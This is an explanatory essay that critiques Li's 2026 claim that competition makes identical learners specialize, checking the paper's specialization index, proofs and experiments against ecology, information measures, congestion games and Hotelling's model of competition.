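# Whether Competition Makes Learners Specialize, and What That Says About General Intelligence

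## What does it mean for a learner to be general or specialized?

A learner is any system that changes its behavior in response to data or reward, such as a trading program, a neural network, a fish or a medical student. Learners often compete for the same profits, users or food, and one's gains come at another's expense. A population of competing learners sometimes splits up, with each member settling into a part of the environment where it does well, called its niche.

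If learners start out identical, does competition alone make them different? If so, does that tell us whether intelligence is general?

Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, argues that competition makes learners specialize. In Li's algorithm, NichePopulation, only the best performer in each round learns, and learners that start out identical come to specialize in different regimes. A regime is one of several kinds of condition that the environment switches between, such as a rising or a falling market. Li concludes that the tendency to specialize is "a universal property of bounded intelligent systems", meaning systems with limited resources.

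That conclusion bears on a public dispute. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, holds that human intelligence is specialized. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that AI should specialize too. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objects that LeCun is confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and calls brains "extremely general", as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*.

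### Capacity, skills and division of labor

People use "specialized" to describe at least three different things: a learner's capacity, its learned skills, and how a group divides its labor. A doctor who could have trained as a lawyer illustrates all three. Her capacity is the range of things she could come to do, and at eighteen it included both professions. Twenty years later she reads an X-ray at a glance and cannot draft a contract, so her learned skills are narrow, though her capacity may have hardly changed. If the other professional in her town is a lawyer, the two of them divide the labor. If the other one is also a doctor, they do not, even though each doctor's skills are just as narrow.

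Animals show the same separation. Ramesh and Taborsky (2026), in *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour*, watched eleven groups of a cooperatively breeding cichlid fish. Each group faced two chores at once: digging sand out of a shelter and driving off an egg predator. Fish of every size class did both jobs at some point, so the capacity was there throughout. The helpers were mostly generalists, while the breeding females leaned toward digging and the breeding males toward defense. Division of labor was another matter. It ran from almost complete in one group to almost none in another, although the groups had much the same make-up. (The scores are noisy, since in seven of the 33 trials no fish did any work at all.)

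Ramesh and Taborsky also point out that a group can divide its labor without having any specialists. If each helper takes whichever job is free, the work is split at every moment, but over a week every fish does some of everything. So whether a fish looks specialized can depend on how long one watches it.

LeCun and Hassabis are arguing about capacity, while Li's experiment is about what learners come to prefer after training. Each of Li's learners starts with the same prediction methods and the same update rule for every regime, so any of them could have specialized in any regime. Such a population can divide completely into specialists while every member keeps the capacity to do the others' work.

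### Competitive exclusion

Li's expectation that competition produces difference comes from ecology, where a niche is a species' place in its community, meaning what it eats and how it lives. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause described four species of tern that nested side by side on an island in the Black Sea. They chased off predators together but fed in different places. The sandwich tern fished the open sea, the common tern fished near the shore, the little tern fed in swampy shallows, and the blackbeak tern flew inland to hunt locusts and lizards.

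Gause then ran experiments with only one niche. He put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, into tubes and fed them the same amount of bacteria every day. Each species grew to a plateau when alone and stayed near it. When they were together, both grew for about eight days, until they were eating all the food, and then *P. aurelia* gradually drove out *P. caudatum*. A cleaner version of the experiment showed why *P. aurelia* won. It multiplied faster, and it reached 105 units of volume on a food supply that supported only 64 units of *P. caudatum*.

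*The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) states the rule as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two species that do not interbreed fill the same niche in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually displace the other. Hardin illustrates this with a bank that has two depositors, one earning 2 percent and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank takes back half of each account. With yearly interest, the ratio between the accounts doubles about every 7,000 years, and eventually the depositor earning 2.01 percent has everything.

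This principle rules out two species staying alike and both surviving, but it doesn't determine whether they diverge or one dies out. Gause's losing *Paramecium* died out rather than specializing in something else. Defeat can produce a new specialist only if the loser survives and another niche is available. Li's algorithm meets both conditions because it never removes a learner and the environment always has several regimes.

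There are other reasons to be careful with the analogy. Hardin held that nobody can test the principle on its own, because when two similar species coexist, a believer looks harder for some difference between them. He also cited Thomas Park's long-running experiments with two species of flour beetle, in which one species always eliminated the other, but which species survived varied. *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources* (Armstrong and McGehee, 1976) presents a mathematical model in which any number of species coexist on four resources. Earlier proofs that *n* species need at least *n* resources all assumed that growth rates are linear, which Armstrong and McGehee considered very restrictive.

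Experiments with learners can avoid Hardin's circle, at least in principle. The experimenter can start with exact copies of one learner and fix the list of regimes before anyone knows which copies will do well in which regimes.

### Sharing a reward and copying a winner

"Competition" also covers two processes that can push a population in opposite directions. In one, learners in the same niche share its reward. Suppose rising markets yield 12 and falling markets yield 10, split equally among the learners that work them, and four learners all start on rising markets. Each gets 3. If one moves to falling markets, it gets 10, and the three that stay get 4 each. If a second moves, it gets 5 instead of 4. The two learners still on rising markets then get 6 each, and nobody gains by moving again. Crowding has split the population without any communication among the learners.

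Suppose instead that the learners don't share payoffs, so a rising market pays 12 to every learner that works it and a falling market pays 10 to each. If the poorer performers copy the best one, all four end up on rising markets. There are still winners and losers, but the learners become alike. Hardin's bank is closer to this second process, because the better type takes over by multiplying faster and depositors aren't rewarded for being different.

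Under Li's rule, a learner that loses a round does not update, so it cannot copy the winner's improvement. Li gives this as one reason the population does not converge. The cichlids, which were cooperating rather than competing, often repeated each other's chores, which Ramesh and Taborsky call task contagion. They recorded 169 cases in which one fish started a chore within five seconds of another finishing, and in 82 percent of them it took up the same chore.

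### An index for one learner

To say how specialized a learner is, one needs its distribution over regimes: the share of its effort, or of its acquired preference, that goes to each. Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. For shares α₁ to α_R over R regimes,

H(α) = −(α₁ log α₁ + … + α_R log α_R).

Entropy is 0 when one regime has everything and reaches its maximum, log R, when all shares are equal. Li's specialization index (SI) turns this around and puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

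SI(α) = 1 − H(α) / log R.

A learner with 82 percent of its distribution on one of four regimes and 6 percent on each of the others has an index of about 0.52. In natural logarithms, the large share contributes 0.163 to the entropy and the three small shares together contribute 0.506, for a total of 0.669. The maximum entropy is log 4, or 1.386. Dividing the total by the maximum gives 0.483, and subtracting that from 1 gives the index.

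That may seem low for a learner so concentrated on one regime, but the scale takes some practice to read. A learner with 70 percent on one regime and 10 percent on each of the others scores only 0.32, and it would need more than 92 percent on its main regime to score 0.75. A learner that splits its effort evenly between two regimes and ignores the other two scores 0.50, almost the same as the 82 percent learner, although it behaves quite differently. Li correctly calculates 0.518 for the example in one appendix passage, but a later table gives 0.71 for the same distribution. The table's other three final scores are also too high, at 0.58, 0.62 and 0.60 instead of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.43. The table looks like an illustration rather than data, but its scores are still a poor guide to the scale.

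### A measure for the population

The index measures how specialized a single learner is. If four learners all work only in rising markets, each scores a perfect 1, and so does the average, even though no one covers falling markets and the learners haven't divided the labor.

The problem appears in one of Li's proofs, which is meant to show that the expected index falls to zero as a single regime comes to dominate the environment. Under the paper's formula, the index should rise to 1, because every learner ends up fixed on that regime. Li concedes that the individual scores are high, but gets zero by switching to an "effective" specialization, which requires learners to pick different regimes and for which the paper gives no formula.

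A suitable formula exists. Average the learners' distributions, take the entropy of that average, and subtract the average entropy of the individual learners:

D = H(average distribution) − average of H(each learner).

If four learners are all on the same regime, their average distribution is entirely on that regime. The average and each learner have entropy 0, so D = 0. If each learner is on a different one of four regimes, the average distribution is even across all four and has entropy log 4. Each learner's own entropy is still 0, so D = log 4.

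| Four learners, four regimes | Average SI | D | D / log 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spread evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All on the same regime | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two on one regime, two on another | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| One on each regime | 1 | 1.39 | 1 |
| Each 82 percent on a different regime | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

D divided by log R equals the learners' average SI minus the SI of their average distribution. The average SI is therefore an upper limit on this normalized division of labor, and the population falls below that limit to the extent that its learners concentrate on the same regimes. The average SI alone doesn't show whether the learners differ from one another.

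*Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) applies D, usually called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, to pairs of simulated cooks in a video game. D is 1 (with logarithms to base 2) if one cook fills the pot and the other serves the soup, because their actions do not overlap, and 0 if each makes whole soups alone. The cooks share a single reward and do not compete, so a high D is not evidence of competition.

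Biologists call the same quantity mutual entropy. It measures how much knowing which individual is at work tells you about the task. Gorelick (2007) traces its use as a measure of the breadth of ecological niches to 1971, and of the division of labor in social insects to 2004. Researchers usually divide it by another quantity so that it runs from 0 to 1, and the result depends on the divisor. Ramesh and Taborsky divide by the geometric mean of two entropies, one for how the work is spread over the fish and one for how it is spread over the tasks.

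Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts*, divide by the smaller of the two entropies and calculate the score from performance instead of effort. They trained initially identical neural networks on a mixture of six kinds of image, such as faces, flowers and aerial views, and recorded which network did best on each image. If one network is best everywhere, the score is 0. But if one of six networks is best on five kinds of image, another is best on the sixth, and the other four are best at nothing, the score is a perfect 1, because the kind of image fully determines the winner. Davtyan and colleagues therefore add a second number, utilization, the entropy of the winners divided by its maximum. In this example, it is only 0.25.

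Neither number measures how far the best network is ahead of the others. A network that is only slightly better than the others on faces counts as the expert on faces, even if the other five do nearly as well. Such a population would have a division of labor, but its members' skills would hardly be narrow. To detect this, Davtyan and colleagues also report how the worst network does on each image.

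## Do identical learners specialize when only the winner learns?

To test whether competition alone produces specialists, Li ran eight identical learners through 500 rounds of forecasting. In the cryptocurrency version, the market in each round is in one of four regimes (rising, falling, sideways or volatile). The learners know the regime but have to find out which of five forecasting methods works best in it.

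All eight learners make a forecast in every round, but under a winner-take-all rule, only the one with the highest score learns from it.

### One round, step by step

Each learner keeps a separate belief about every method in every regime, so with five methods and four regimes it has 20 beliefs. Each belief is a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is as the method's true quality. Two numbers set the curve's shape. Every belief starts as Beta(1, 1), a flat line, which means the learner has no idea how good the method is.

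A learner chooses a method by Thompson sampling, which means it draws one random number from each of its five curves for the current regime and uses the method with the highest draw. A method with a good record tends to produce high draws, but an unfamiliar method sometimes produces the highest one, so the learner keeps experimenting.

Li traces the first round of a cryptocurrency run. The market is rising, which happens with probability 0.30. Learner 1 draws 0.82 for long momentum and less for the other four methods, so it uses long momentum. This method extends the price movement of the last 20 periods. Learner 6 happens to choose it too. Learner 3 chooses mean reversion, which is based on prices returning to their average.

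A learner's reward is its method's quality in that regime, taken from a table, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. Learners 1 and 6 both use long momentum, which has a quality of 0.90 in rising markets. Learner 1 has noise of +0.07, so it scores 0.97 and wins. Learner 6 has noise of −0.02 and scores 0.88. Learner 3 scores only 0.32 because it uses mean reversion, which does badly in rising markets.

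Learner 1 then updates its belief about long momentum in rising markets to Beta(2, 1), which raises its mean from 0.50 to 0.67. Its affinity for rising markets, meaning the share of its preference that goes to that regime, grows from 0.25 to 0.333, and its other three affinities shrink to 0.222 each. The specialization index (SI) is calculated from these affinities. Li reports an SI of 0.041 for learner 1 after this round, but the formula gives 0.013.

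A win in a regime makes the learner more likely to use the same method the next time that regime comes up. Before its first win there, it picks each of the five methods a fifth of the time. After *k* wins there, all with one method, it picks that method with probability (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 5), which is the chance that a draw from Beta(*k* + 1, 1) exceeds all four draws from uniform distributions between 0 and 1. This probability is a third after one win, 60 percent after five and 73 percent after ten.

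Li relies on this feedback. Noise decides the first few rounds, so different learners win in different regimes. The winners get better at choosing methods in the regimes where they won, and then they win there more often. The losers can't catch up by copying the winners or by learning from their own mistakes. The second number in the Beta distribution never changes, so a learner can find out that another method has won but not that a method is bad.

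### A bonus for staying in one's niche

The algorithm has an optional bonus, scaled by a number called λ (lambda). When a learner is in the regime for which it has the highest affinity, the program multiplies its reward by 1 + (λ × affinity). If λ is 0.3, a learner with an affinity of 0.82 for rising markets gets about 1.25 times its usual reward there.

The bonus can outweigh a difference in skill. Short momentum is only the third-best method in rising markets, with a quality of 0.80. The bonus lifts it to about 1.00 for the specialist, while a learner without the bonus averages 0.90 with the best method. The specialist therefore tends to keep winning in rising markets even if a rival uses a better method.

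Because of this, the runs with λ = 0 matter most for the claim that competition alone is enough to make learners specialize. Li ran 30 trials per condition in each of six domains and compared the results with those of a population that picks methods at random.

| Domain | Regimes | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 4 | 0.314 | 0.415 | 0.786 | 0.856 | 0.132 |
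| Commodities | 4 | 0.302 | 0.409 | 0.773 | 0.848 | 0.132 |
| Weather | 4 | 0.305 | 0.412 | 0.758 | 0.858 | 0.132 |
| Solar irradiance | 4 | 0.256 | 0.383 | 0.764 | 0.853 | 0.132 |
| New York taxi traffic | 6 | 0.294 | 0.331 | 0.573 | 0.790 | 0.103 |
| Air quality | 4 | 0.501 | 0.588 | 0.826 | 0.800 | 0.132 |
| Mean SI | | 0.329 | 0.423 | 0.747 | 0.834 | 0.127 |

The mean SI is 0.747 with the bonus at 0.3 and 0.329 without it. Li expects skeptics to attribute most of the specialization to the bonus, and replies that it is "an accelerant, not the cause". On this view, the important comparison is between 0.329 and the random population's 0.127, and a bonus would not make learners specialize without competition. That last claim is untested, because Li doesn't report a run with the bonus and no competition. Li also slightly overstates the result in the introduction, claiming that SI exceeds 0.30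 in every domain without the bonus (λ = 0), when it doesn't in solar irradiance or traffic.

### What the index measures without the bonus

A bigger problem is that affinity has no effect when λ is 0. Learners choose methods using their beliefs, and the highest raw reward wins. Neither step uses affinity, which is updated after each win. The SI at λ = 0 therefore summarizes where each learner has won, weighted toward its recent wins. It doesn't measure the learner's preferences, since all eight learners enter every round regardless of the regime.

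The eight learners can still develop real differences in skill through their beliefs about methods. But those beliefs are separate for each of the four regimes, and without the bonus nothing connects one regime to another. Becoming good at rising markets doesn't make a learner worse at falling ones, or less likely to become the best at them.

Suppose each of the four contests ends with one clear leader, chosen at random from the eight learners. The four leaders will all be different learners 41 percent of the time, and on average there will be 3.3 different leaders. That is a fair amount of division of labor, but it comes from chance, since nothing pushes a learner away from a regime that another learner is already good at.

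Li does describe such a push, in which the weaker of two learners specializing in rising markets is supposed to "migrate" to volatile markets after losing repeatedly. The algorithm doesn't allow this, because losing changes nothing about a learner and no learner can choose its regime. A learner's affinity moves toward volatile markets only when it wins in one, and having a rival in rising markets doesn't make that win any easier.

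A learner's lead may not last, either. Several learners can discover that long momentum works in rising markets, and once they all use it most of the time, noise determines which of them wins.

An average SI of 0.329 also doesn't require any division of labor. Eight learners with the same record would have the same affinities, and if those were 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their average SI would be 0.32. Li shows four learners that end up preferring four different regimes, but this is to illustrate the intended result, and the paper reports no population-level score for regimes.

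A shared record seems most likely in air quality, which has by far the highest SI at λ = 0. Its regimes are official pollution categories for New York: good, moderate, unhealthy for sensitive groups, and unhealthy. Li attributes the high SI to unusually clear differences between regimes in which methods work best. But New York's air is seldom in the two unhealthy categories. If the simulated regimes are as unevenly distributed as the real ones, all eight learners will win mostly in good or moderate air and get a high SI as a result. Excluding air quality, the mean SI at λ = 0 is 0.294.

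### How much luck can produce

A fair test would compare 0.329 with the SI that luck alone produces under the same update rule. That luck-only SI depends on the rule, and Li gives two rules.

In the main text, the program moves the winner's affinity for the current regime a tenth of the way toward 1, then rescales all four affinities so that they add up to 1. In the traced round, this would take learner 1 from 0.25 to 0.302. In the appendix, the program also subtracts 0.033 from each of the other affinities before rescaling, but never lets one fall below 0.01. Learner 1 reaches 0.333 because of this subtraction.

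The rule in the main text can't have produced the reported results. Eight learners share 500 wins, or about 62 each. A learner that won all 62 in one regime would end up with an affinity of 0.87 and an SI of 0.61, and no other division of the wins gives a higher average. The reported averages for the five domains with four regimes run from 0.758 to 0.826 at λ = 0.3. The maximum under the appendix rule is about 0.88, which is above the highest average in the table, 0.858. Unless some setting differed from those in the paper, the experiments probably used the appendix rule or something close to it.

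This matters because it determines whether the effect of a lucky streak fades. Suppose a learner has an affinity of 0.50 for rising markets and 0.167 for each of the others, and its next win is equally likely to come in any regime. Under the main-text rule, its affinity for rising markets will be 0.477 on average after that win, so the effect of a lucky streak gradually fades. Under the appendix rule, the average will be 0.501, so the effect doesn't fade and the learner's affinities wander.

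The affinities can change a lot over 62 wins. At the start, each win raises one affinity by 0.083 and lowers the others by 0.028. If we ignore the upper and lower limits on affinity, the total change after 62 steps of that size has a standard deviation of about 0.38. As a rough guide to the resulting SI, the average would be 0.22 if every possible set of four affinities were equally likely. That is well above the random baseline of 0.132 and not far below the 0.256 for solar irradiance at λ = 0.

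The problem gets worse when some regimes occur more often than others. In the traced example, rising markets come up 30 percent of the time. If the other three regimes split the rest evenly, and the learner's wins follow the same pattern, one more win raises the affinity of 0.50 to 0.506 on average. This small gain recurs with each win and applies to all eight learners, so they would drift toward the same regime. Their average SI would rise even though none of them was better at that regime than the others.

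The random baseline doesn't settle the matter, because Li doesn't explain how it was calculated. It is 0.132 in all five domains with four regimes. The domains differ in their methods and regimes, so learners that had really competed in each would be unlikely to get the same average to three decimal places. The figure seems to depend only on the number of regimes. If so, it can't show what random winners would score in any particular domain.

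The very large effect sizes don't help answer the question either. Li reports values of Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, from 15.86 to 32.06, where 0.8 counts as large. These compare the runs with a bonus (λ = 0.3) to a homogeneous population in which all eight learners always use the same method. That population has an SI of about 0.002 and hardly varies, so comparing it with almost any population whose affinities moved would give a very large *d*.

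A better control, which would be easy to run, would pick each round's winner at random and leave everything else unchanged. If the average SI at λ = 0 were clearly higher than in that control, skill would be contributing something beyond luck. Showing that the learners had divided the regimes among themselves would still require a population measure, such as the D described earlier.

### A bound that is zero without the bonus

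Li also offers a theoretical argument, Proposition 2, for a minimum level of specialization. With *R* equally common regimes, a learning rate η and *T* rounds, the expected SI is supposed to be at least

λ/(1 + λ) × (1 − 1/*R*) × (1 − e^(−η*T*/*R*)).

For λ = 0.3 and four regimes, this comes to 0.17, and Li counts the observed 0.75 as confirmation. For λ = 0 it comes to zero, so the proposition does not support the claim that competition is enough without a bonus.

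The derivation has trouble with the bonus too. It treats affinity as something a learner chooses in order to maximize its reward, whereas in the algorithm affinity is only a record of wins. The best choice turns out to be an affinity of 1 for a single regime. Li then says that learners also need to explore, and replaces that answer, without deriving the new one, with

λ/(1 + λ) + 1/(*R*(1 + λ)).

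At λ = 0 this is 1/*R*, so the supposedly optimal learner is a perfect generalist. At λ = 0.3 with four regimes it is 0.423. If the rest is spread evenly, the SI is 0.05, below the claimed minimum of 0.17.

Li uses the same proposition to explain why traffic has the lowest SI at λ = 0.3, saying that more regimes lower the maximum possible score and traffic has six. But the factor (1 − 1/*R*) is 0.83 for six regimes and 0.75 for four, so the formula implies the opposite. Li's other explanations are that traffic regimes overlap and follow each other in a regular order. The overlap may matter. The order shouldn't matter if the program draws each round's regime independently, as the published algorithm does.

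The size of the shortfall in traffic is uncertain because one table gives an SI of 0.573 at λ = 0.3 and another gives 0.68. With 30 trials and a standard deviation of 0.051, two runs of the same experiment would rarely differ that much by chance.

Alongside Proposition 3, the single-regime argument described earlier, Li states that SI was below 0.10 in single-regime experiments but gives no further details. The formula should give a high score there, so a result below 0.10 would require a different measure or learners that hardly ever won.

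### Better forecasts without a population

Specialization would be useful if it improved forecasts. Li reports that the competing learners outperformed the homogeneous population by an average of 26.5 percent, with gains ranging from 9.9 percent for air quality to 41.6 percent for cryptocurrency.

The homogeneous population uses whichever single method is best overall, even in regimes where that method does badly. A single learner could instead change its method when the regime changes. Every learner in the experiment is equipped to do this, because it has access to the current regime and keeps separate beliefs for each one. The table of method qualities for cryptocurrency roughly indicates how well such a learner could do.

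| Method | Rising | Falling | Sideways | Volatile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.450 |
| Short momentum | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Long momentum | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Mean reversion | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.575 |
| Trend line | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.613 |
| Best method in each regime | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.825 |

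If the four regimes are equally common, the best single method averages 0.625. One learner that used long momentum in rising and falling markets and mean reversion in the other two would average 0.825, which is 32 percent better. A single learner could therefore get about three quarters of the reported gain without competition. Li lists as limitations that the paper doesn't compare its results with those of a forecaster that switches perfectly or a group of learners that don't compete.

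The competing population's reported performance is 0.886, better than perfect switching would achieve on these numbers. One possible reason is that the score counts only the winner's reward in each round. The best of eight noisy rewards is usually a lucky one, so such a score would overestimate forecasting skill.

The same table makes it unclear what data the experiments used. Li describes them as tests on real-world records, such as 8,766 daily cryptocurrency prices and 116,834 hourly solar measurements. But the traced round takes its rewards from the table plus noise, and Li doesn't explain where the table's round numbers came from. The homogeneous population's reported score for cryptocurrency is 0.626, almost identical to the 0.625 calculated above. That could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the rewards came from the table rather than from the prices, and the six domains are six versions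 of one simulation. Agreement among them would then be weak evidence about real markets or weather.

Li acknowledges designing each domain's list of methods so that different methods win in different regimes. The regimes were also defined by hand in advance, using simple rules such as moving averages. The experiments therefore test only whether learners specialize when the opportunity to do so has been built in.

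As further evidence of a division of labor, Li reports that learners made substantial use of 87 percent of the available methods. In cryptocurrency they did so with 79 percent, or about four of the five methods, but only two of the five are ever the best choice, so some learners must have relied on inferior methods. This is expected when learners never find out that a method is bad, and it doesn't obviously benefit the population.

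Copies of one learner can also come to prefer different methods without competing. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) discusses earlier work by Halder and colleagues, who showed that ordinary Thompson sampling can be unstable, especially when two options are equally good. Instability means that the number of times a learner uses each option stays partly random however long it runs, instead of settling near a predictable figure. Two copies can therefore end up with different habits only because their early draws differed. Li's table has no exact ties for first place, but long momentum and the trend line are only 0.05 apart in rising markets, a third of the standard deviation of the noise.

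### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Li also compares the algorithm with three methods from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several learners improve by trial and error in a shared environment. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each learner separately estimates the value of its actions. QMIX combines their estimates into one for the whole group, and MAPPO trains the learners with a shared critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect.

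| SI by domain | NichePopulation, λ = 0.3 | QMIX | IQL | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 0.758 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| Commodities | 0.763 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Weather | 0.716 | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.314 |
| Solar irradiance | 0.788 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.120 |

The headline result, that NichePopulation specializes 4.3 times as much as the best alternative, is for cryptocurrency. The ratio of the averages is 4.5. But QMIX and IQL have identical scores in all four domains, which is very unlikely for two algorithms that learn in different ways. Either the code or the table has a mistake, or the part of QMIX that distinguishes it from IQL had no effect. Li also doesn't explain how SI was calculated for learners that have no niche affinity.

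Even if the numbers are right, the comparison is between an algorithm that rewards learners for staying in their niche and three that don't. Without that reward (λ = 0), NichePopulation scores 0.305 in weather, below all three alternatives. Li used published settings for the alternatives without tuning them, and concedes that tuning might raise their scores. It is also unclear why specializing less should count against the alternatives, since they are designed to earn reward and the comparison doesn't include how much they earned.

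### Scarce practice and limited capacity

Each of Li's learners has room for a belief about every method in every regime, and learning about one regime never overwrites what it knows about another, so its capacity doesn't force it to specialize. But it lacks practice, because its 62 wins are spread over 20 beliefs. That gives it about three useful experiences per belief, compared with 25 if it were the only learner.

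In other systems, breadth is a disadvantage. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a market-like economy of language-model agents whose prompts, the written instructions that guide them, change in response to feedback. An agent with a narrow job acquired concrete rules against the mistakes it kept making. A generalist with many jobs mostly acquired general warnings, which made its prompt longer but not more competitive, and it never dominated the market. Specialists have an advantage there because everything a learner knows must go into one text, a constraint Li's learners don't have.

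But less capacity doesn't always mean more specialization. Davtyan and colleagues trained populations of four image-recognition networks that cooperate rather than compete, with 14, 43 or 103 million parameters each. The largest networks specialized earliest. They think this is because larger networks produce more informative signals, which make it easier to tell which network is best at what. Populations of eight specialized later than populations of four, because each network got less practice at choosing which other network to get help from.

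They also trained a population on an unbalanced mixture of images, the situation in which Li's learners might all acquire the same record. Specialization was somewhat weaker, with a score of 0.75, but the networks did not all specialize in the most common kinds of image, and the work was spread widely, with a utilization of 0.93. Because these scores depend on which network is best at what, they can rule out a shared record, which an average SI cannot.

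*EVOCHAMBER* (2026) reports a specialization index close to Li's figure for λ = 0, but the index appears to mean something different. A pool of language-model agents worked through hard mathematics problems and then three years of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, while the system tracked each agent's competence on each type of task. A different agent became dominant in each contest year. The index rose from about 0.1 to about 0.3, which the paper attributes to the pool relying more on a single agent where the tasks were hardest. Because the index can rise when one agent does more of the work, this result doesn't replicate Li's.

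No independent replication of Li's experiments appears to have been published. Li's personal website mentions two extensions, neither of which seems to have a public paper yet. One applies the algorithm to prompts for language models. The other concerns a "Blind Synchronization Effect", in which competitors that can't see the current regime still develop patterns of specialization that track it over time.

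The website also calls NichePopulation a "fitness-proportional" mechanism, which normally means that better performers get proportionally more chances to reproduce or learn. But in the paper, only the best performer learns. Li calls this strictness a "structural necessity", arguing that milder competition would let learners hedge across niches. The paper does not test milder competition, such as letting the top three learn or dividing the reward in proportion to performance. Li leaves those variants to future work.

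## When does competition make competitors differ, and when does it make them alike?

Li argues on theoretical grounds that identical competitors can't stay identical. In Proposition 1, Li states that if learners outnumber regimes and only the winner earns anything, a population in which two learners have identical niche affinities is never in a Nash equilibrium. This means at least one learner could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

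Proposition 1 can't be right as stated, because it would rule out the outcome Li wants to explain. If eight learners each specialize completely in one of four regimes, at least two must share a specialty. According to Proposition 1, that population would be unstable, even if each regime had two specialists.

### Counting the newcomer

The error is in one line of the proof. Li assumes that *k* learners in a regime worth *V* get *V*/*k* each, minus a cost of competing. When a learner leaves a crowded regime for one that already has *k* learners, Li gives its payoff there as *V*/(*k* − 1). But the new regime would then have *k* + 1 learners, so its share would be *V*/(*k* + 1).

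Suppose eight learners are split evenly among four regimes, each worth *V*. If competing costs the same in every regime, the cost can be ignored. A learner that stays gets *V*/2, while one that moves shares with two others and gets *V*/3, so nobody gains by moving. Li's formula would give the mover the full *V*, twice as much as staying, which is why the arrangement looks unstable in the proof.

A learner gains by moving from regime A to regime B only if V_B/(k_B + 1) is greater than V_A/k_A, where V is a regime's value and k is the number of learners sharing it before the move. When the regimes are equally valuable, A must have at least two more learners than B. If all eight learners crowd into one regime, the first to leave increases its share from V/8 to V, so the crowd breaks up. With six regimes, the number in Li's traffic domain, eight learners can settle with two in each of two regimes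 and one in each of the other four, so some learners still share a regime.

Robert Rosenthal described this kind of game in 1973, and economists now call it a congestion game. Each player's payoff from a resource depends only on how many players use it. Rosenthal showed that these games always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.

The proof uses the sum of *V* + *V*/2 + … + *V*/*k* over all regimes, where *k* is the number of learners in each regime. A learner that moves from A to B removes V_A/k_A from this sum and adds V_B/(k_B + 1), so the sum changes by exactly what the learner gains. Every profitable move therefore raises the sum, and since there are finitely many ways to arrange the learners, the profitable moves must eventually run out.

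Regimes of unequal value attract unequal numbers. If four regimes are worth 4, 2, 1 and 1, eight learners settle like this:

| Value of regime | Learners in it | Each learner gets | A newcomer would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Half the population now has the same specialty, and none of them has a reason to switch. The division of labor is still considerable, with D at 0.875 of its maximum.

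Li's proof assumes that regimes have "comparable values", and without this assumption competition need not make learners differ. If one regime is worth 9 and the other three are worth 1 each, all eight learners can stay in the valuable one, because each gets 1.125 there and would get only 1 elsewhere.

Even eight identical generalists can be in equilibrium. Suppose the four regimes are equally valuable and every learner picks one at random each round. All four are then equally crowded on average, so no learner can do better by favoring one of them. Each regime is empty 10 percent of the time, so some of the reward goes unclaimed and the learners average 0.45*V* instead of 0.50*V*. The equilibrium is also fragile, because if a few learners start to favor rising markets, the others do better by avoiding those markets, and the population begins to split. Li's intuition is therefore sound for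 learners that can choose where to compete, but Li's learners can't.

### Two sellers on a street

In a congestion game, a learner that leaves a regime gives up its share there. A shop that moves down the street, however, may keep its old customers, so competition can make shops more alike instead of more different.

Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, imagined customers spread evenly along a street with two sellers of the same product. Each customer buys one unit from whichever seller is cheaper after adding the cost of carrying it home. Hotelling concluded that if one seller's location is fixed, the other will locate next to it, on the side with more customers. By moving closer, the second seller wins some of the customers between them and keeps those on its other side, who still have no closer seller.

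This is bad for the customers. Their average trip is shortest when the shops are a quarter of the way from each end, and nobody then has to travel more than a quarter of the street. With both shops in the middle, the average trip is twice as long and the longest trip is half the street.

Hotelling thought the same pull explained much more than the location of shops. A street can stand for any scale on which products differ, such as the sourness of cider, or for the range of opinion between two political parties. He complained that "Methodist and Presbyterian churches are too much alike; cider is too homogeneous." He expected the pull to weaken if distant customers bought less, but not enough to bring the sellers to the best locations.

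Fifty years later, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979) found a gap in the argument in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*. Hotelling's sellers also set prices, and when they are close together, no pair of prices is stable. Suppose the street has length 1 and carrying a product from one end to the other costs 1. One seller is a quarter of the way along, and the other has moved to the middle. Hotelling's formulas give prices of 0.92 and 1.08, and the first seller makes a profit of 0.42. But if the first seller cuts its price to just under 0.83, it becomes cheaper for everyone, including customers at its rival's door. It then takes the whole market and nearly doubles its profit, so the rival would have to respond, and the prices never settle.

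If the two sellers are equally far from opposite ends of the market, stable prices exist only when each seller is within a quarter of the market's length from its end. In *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition*, Pitchik and Osborne (1987) note that William Vickrey had independently pointed out the problem in 1964.

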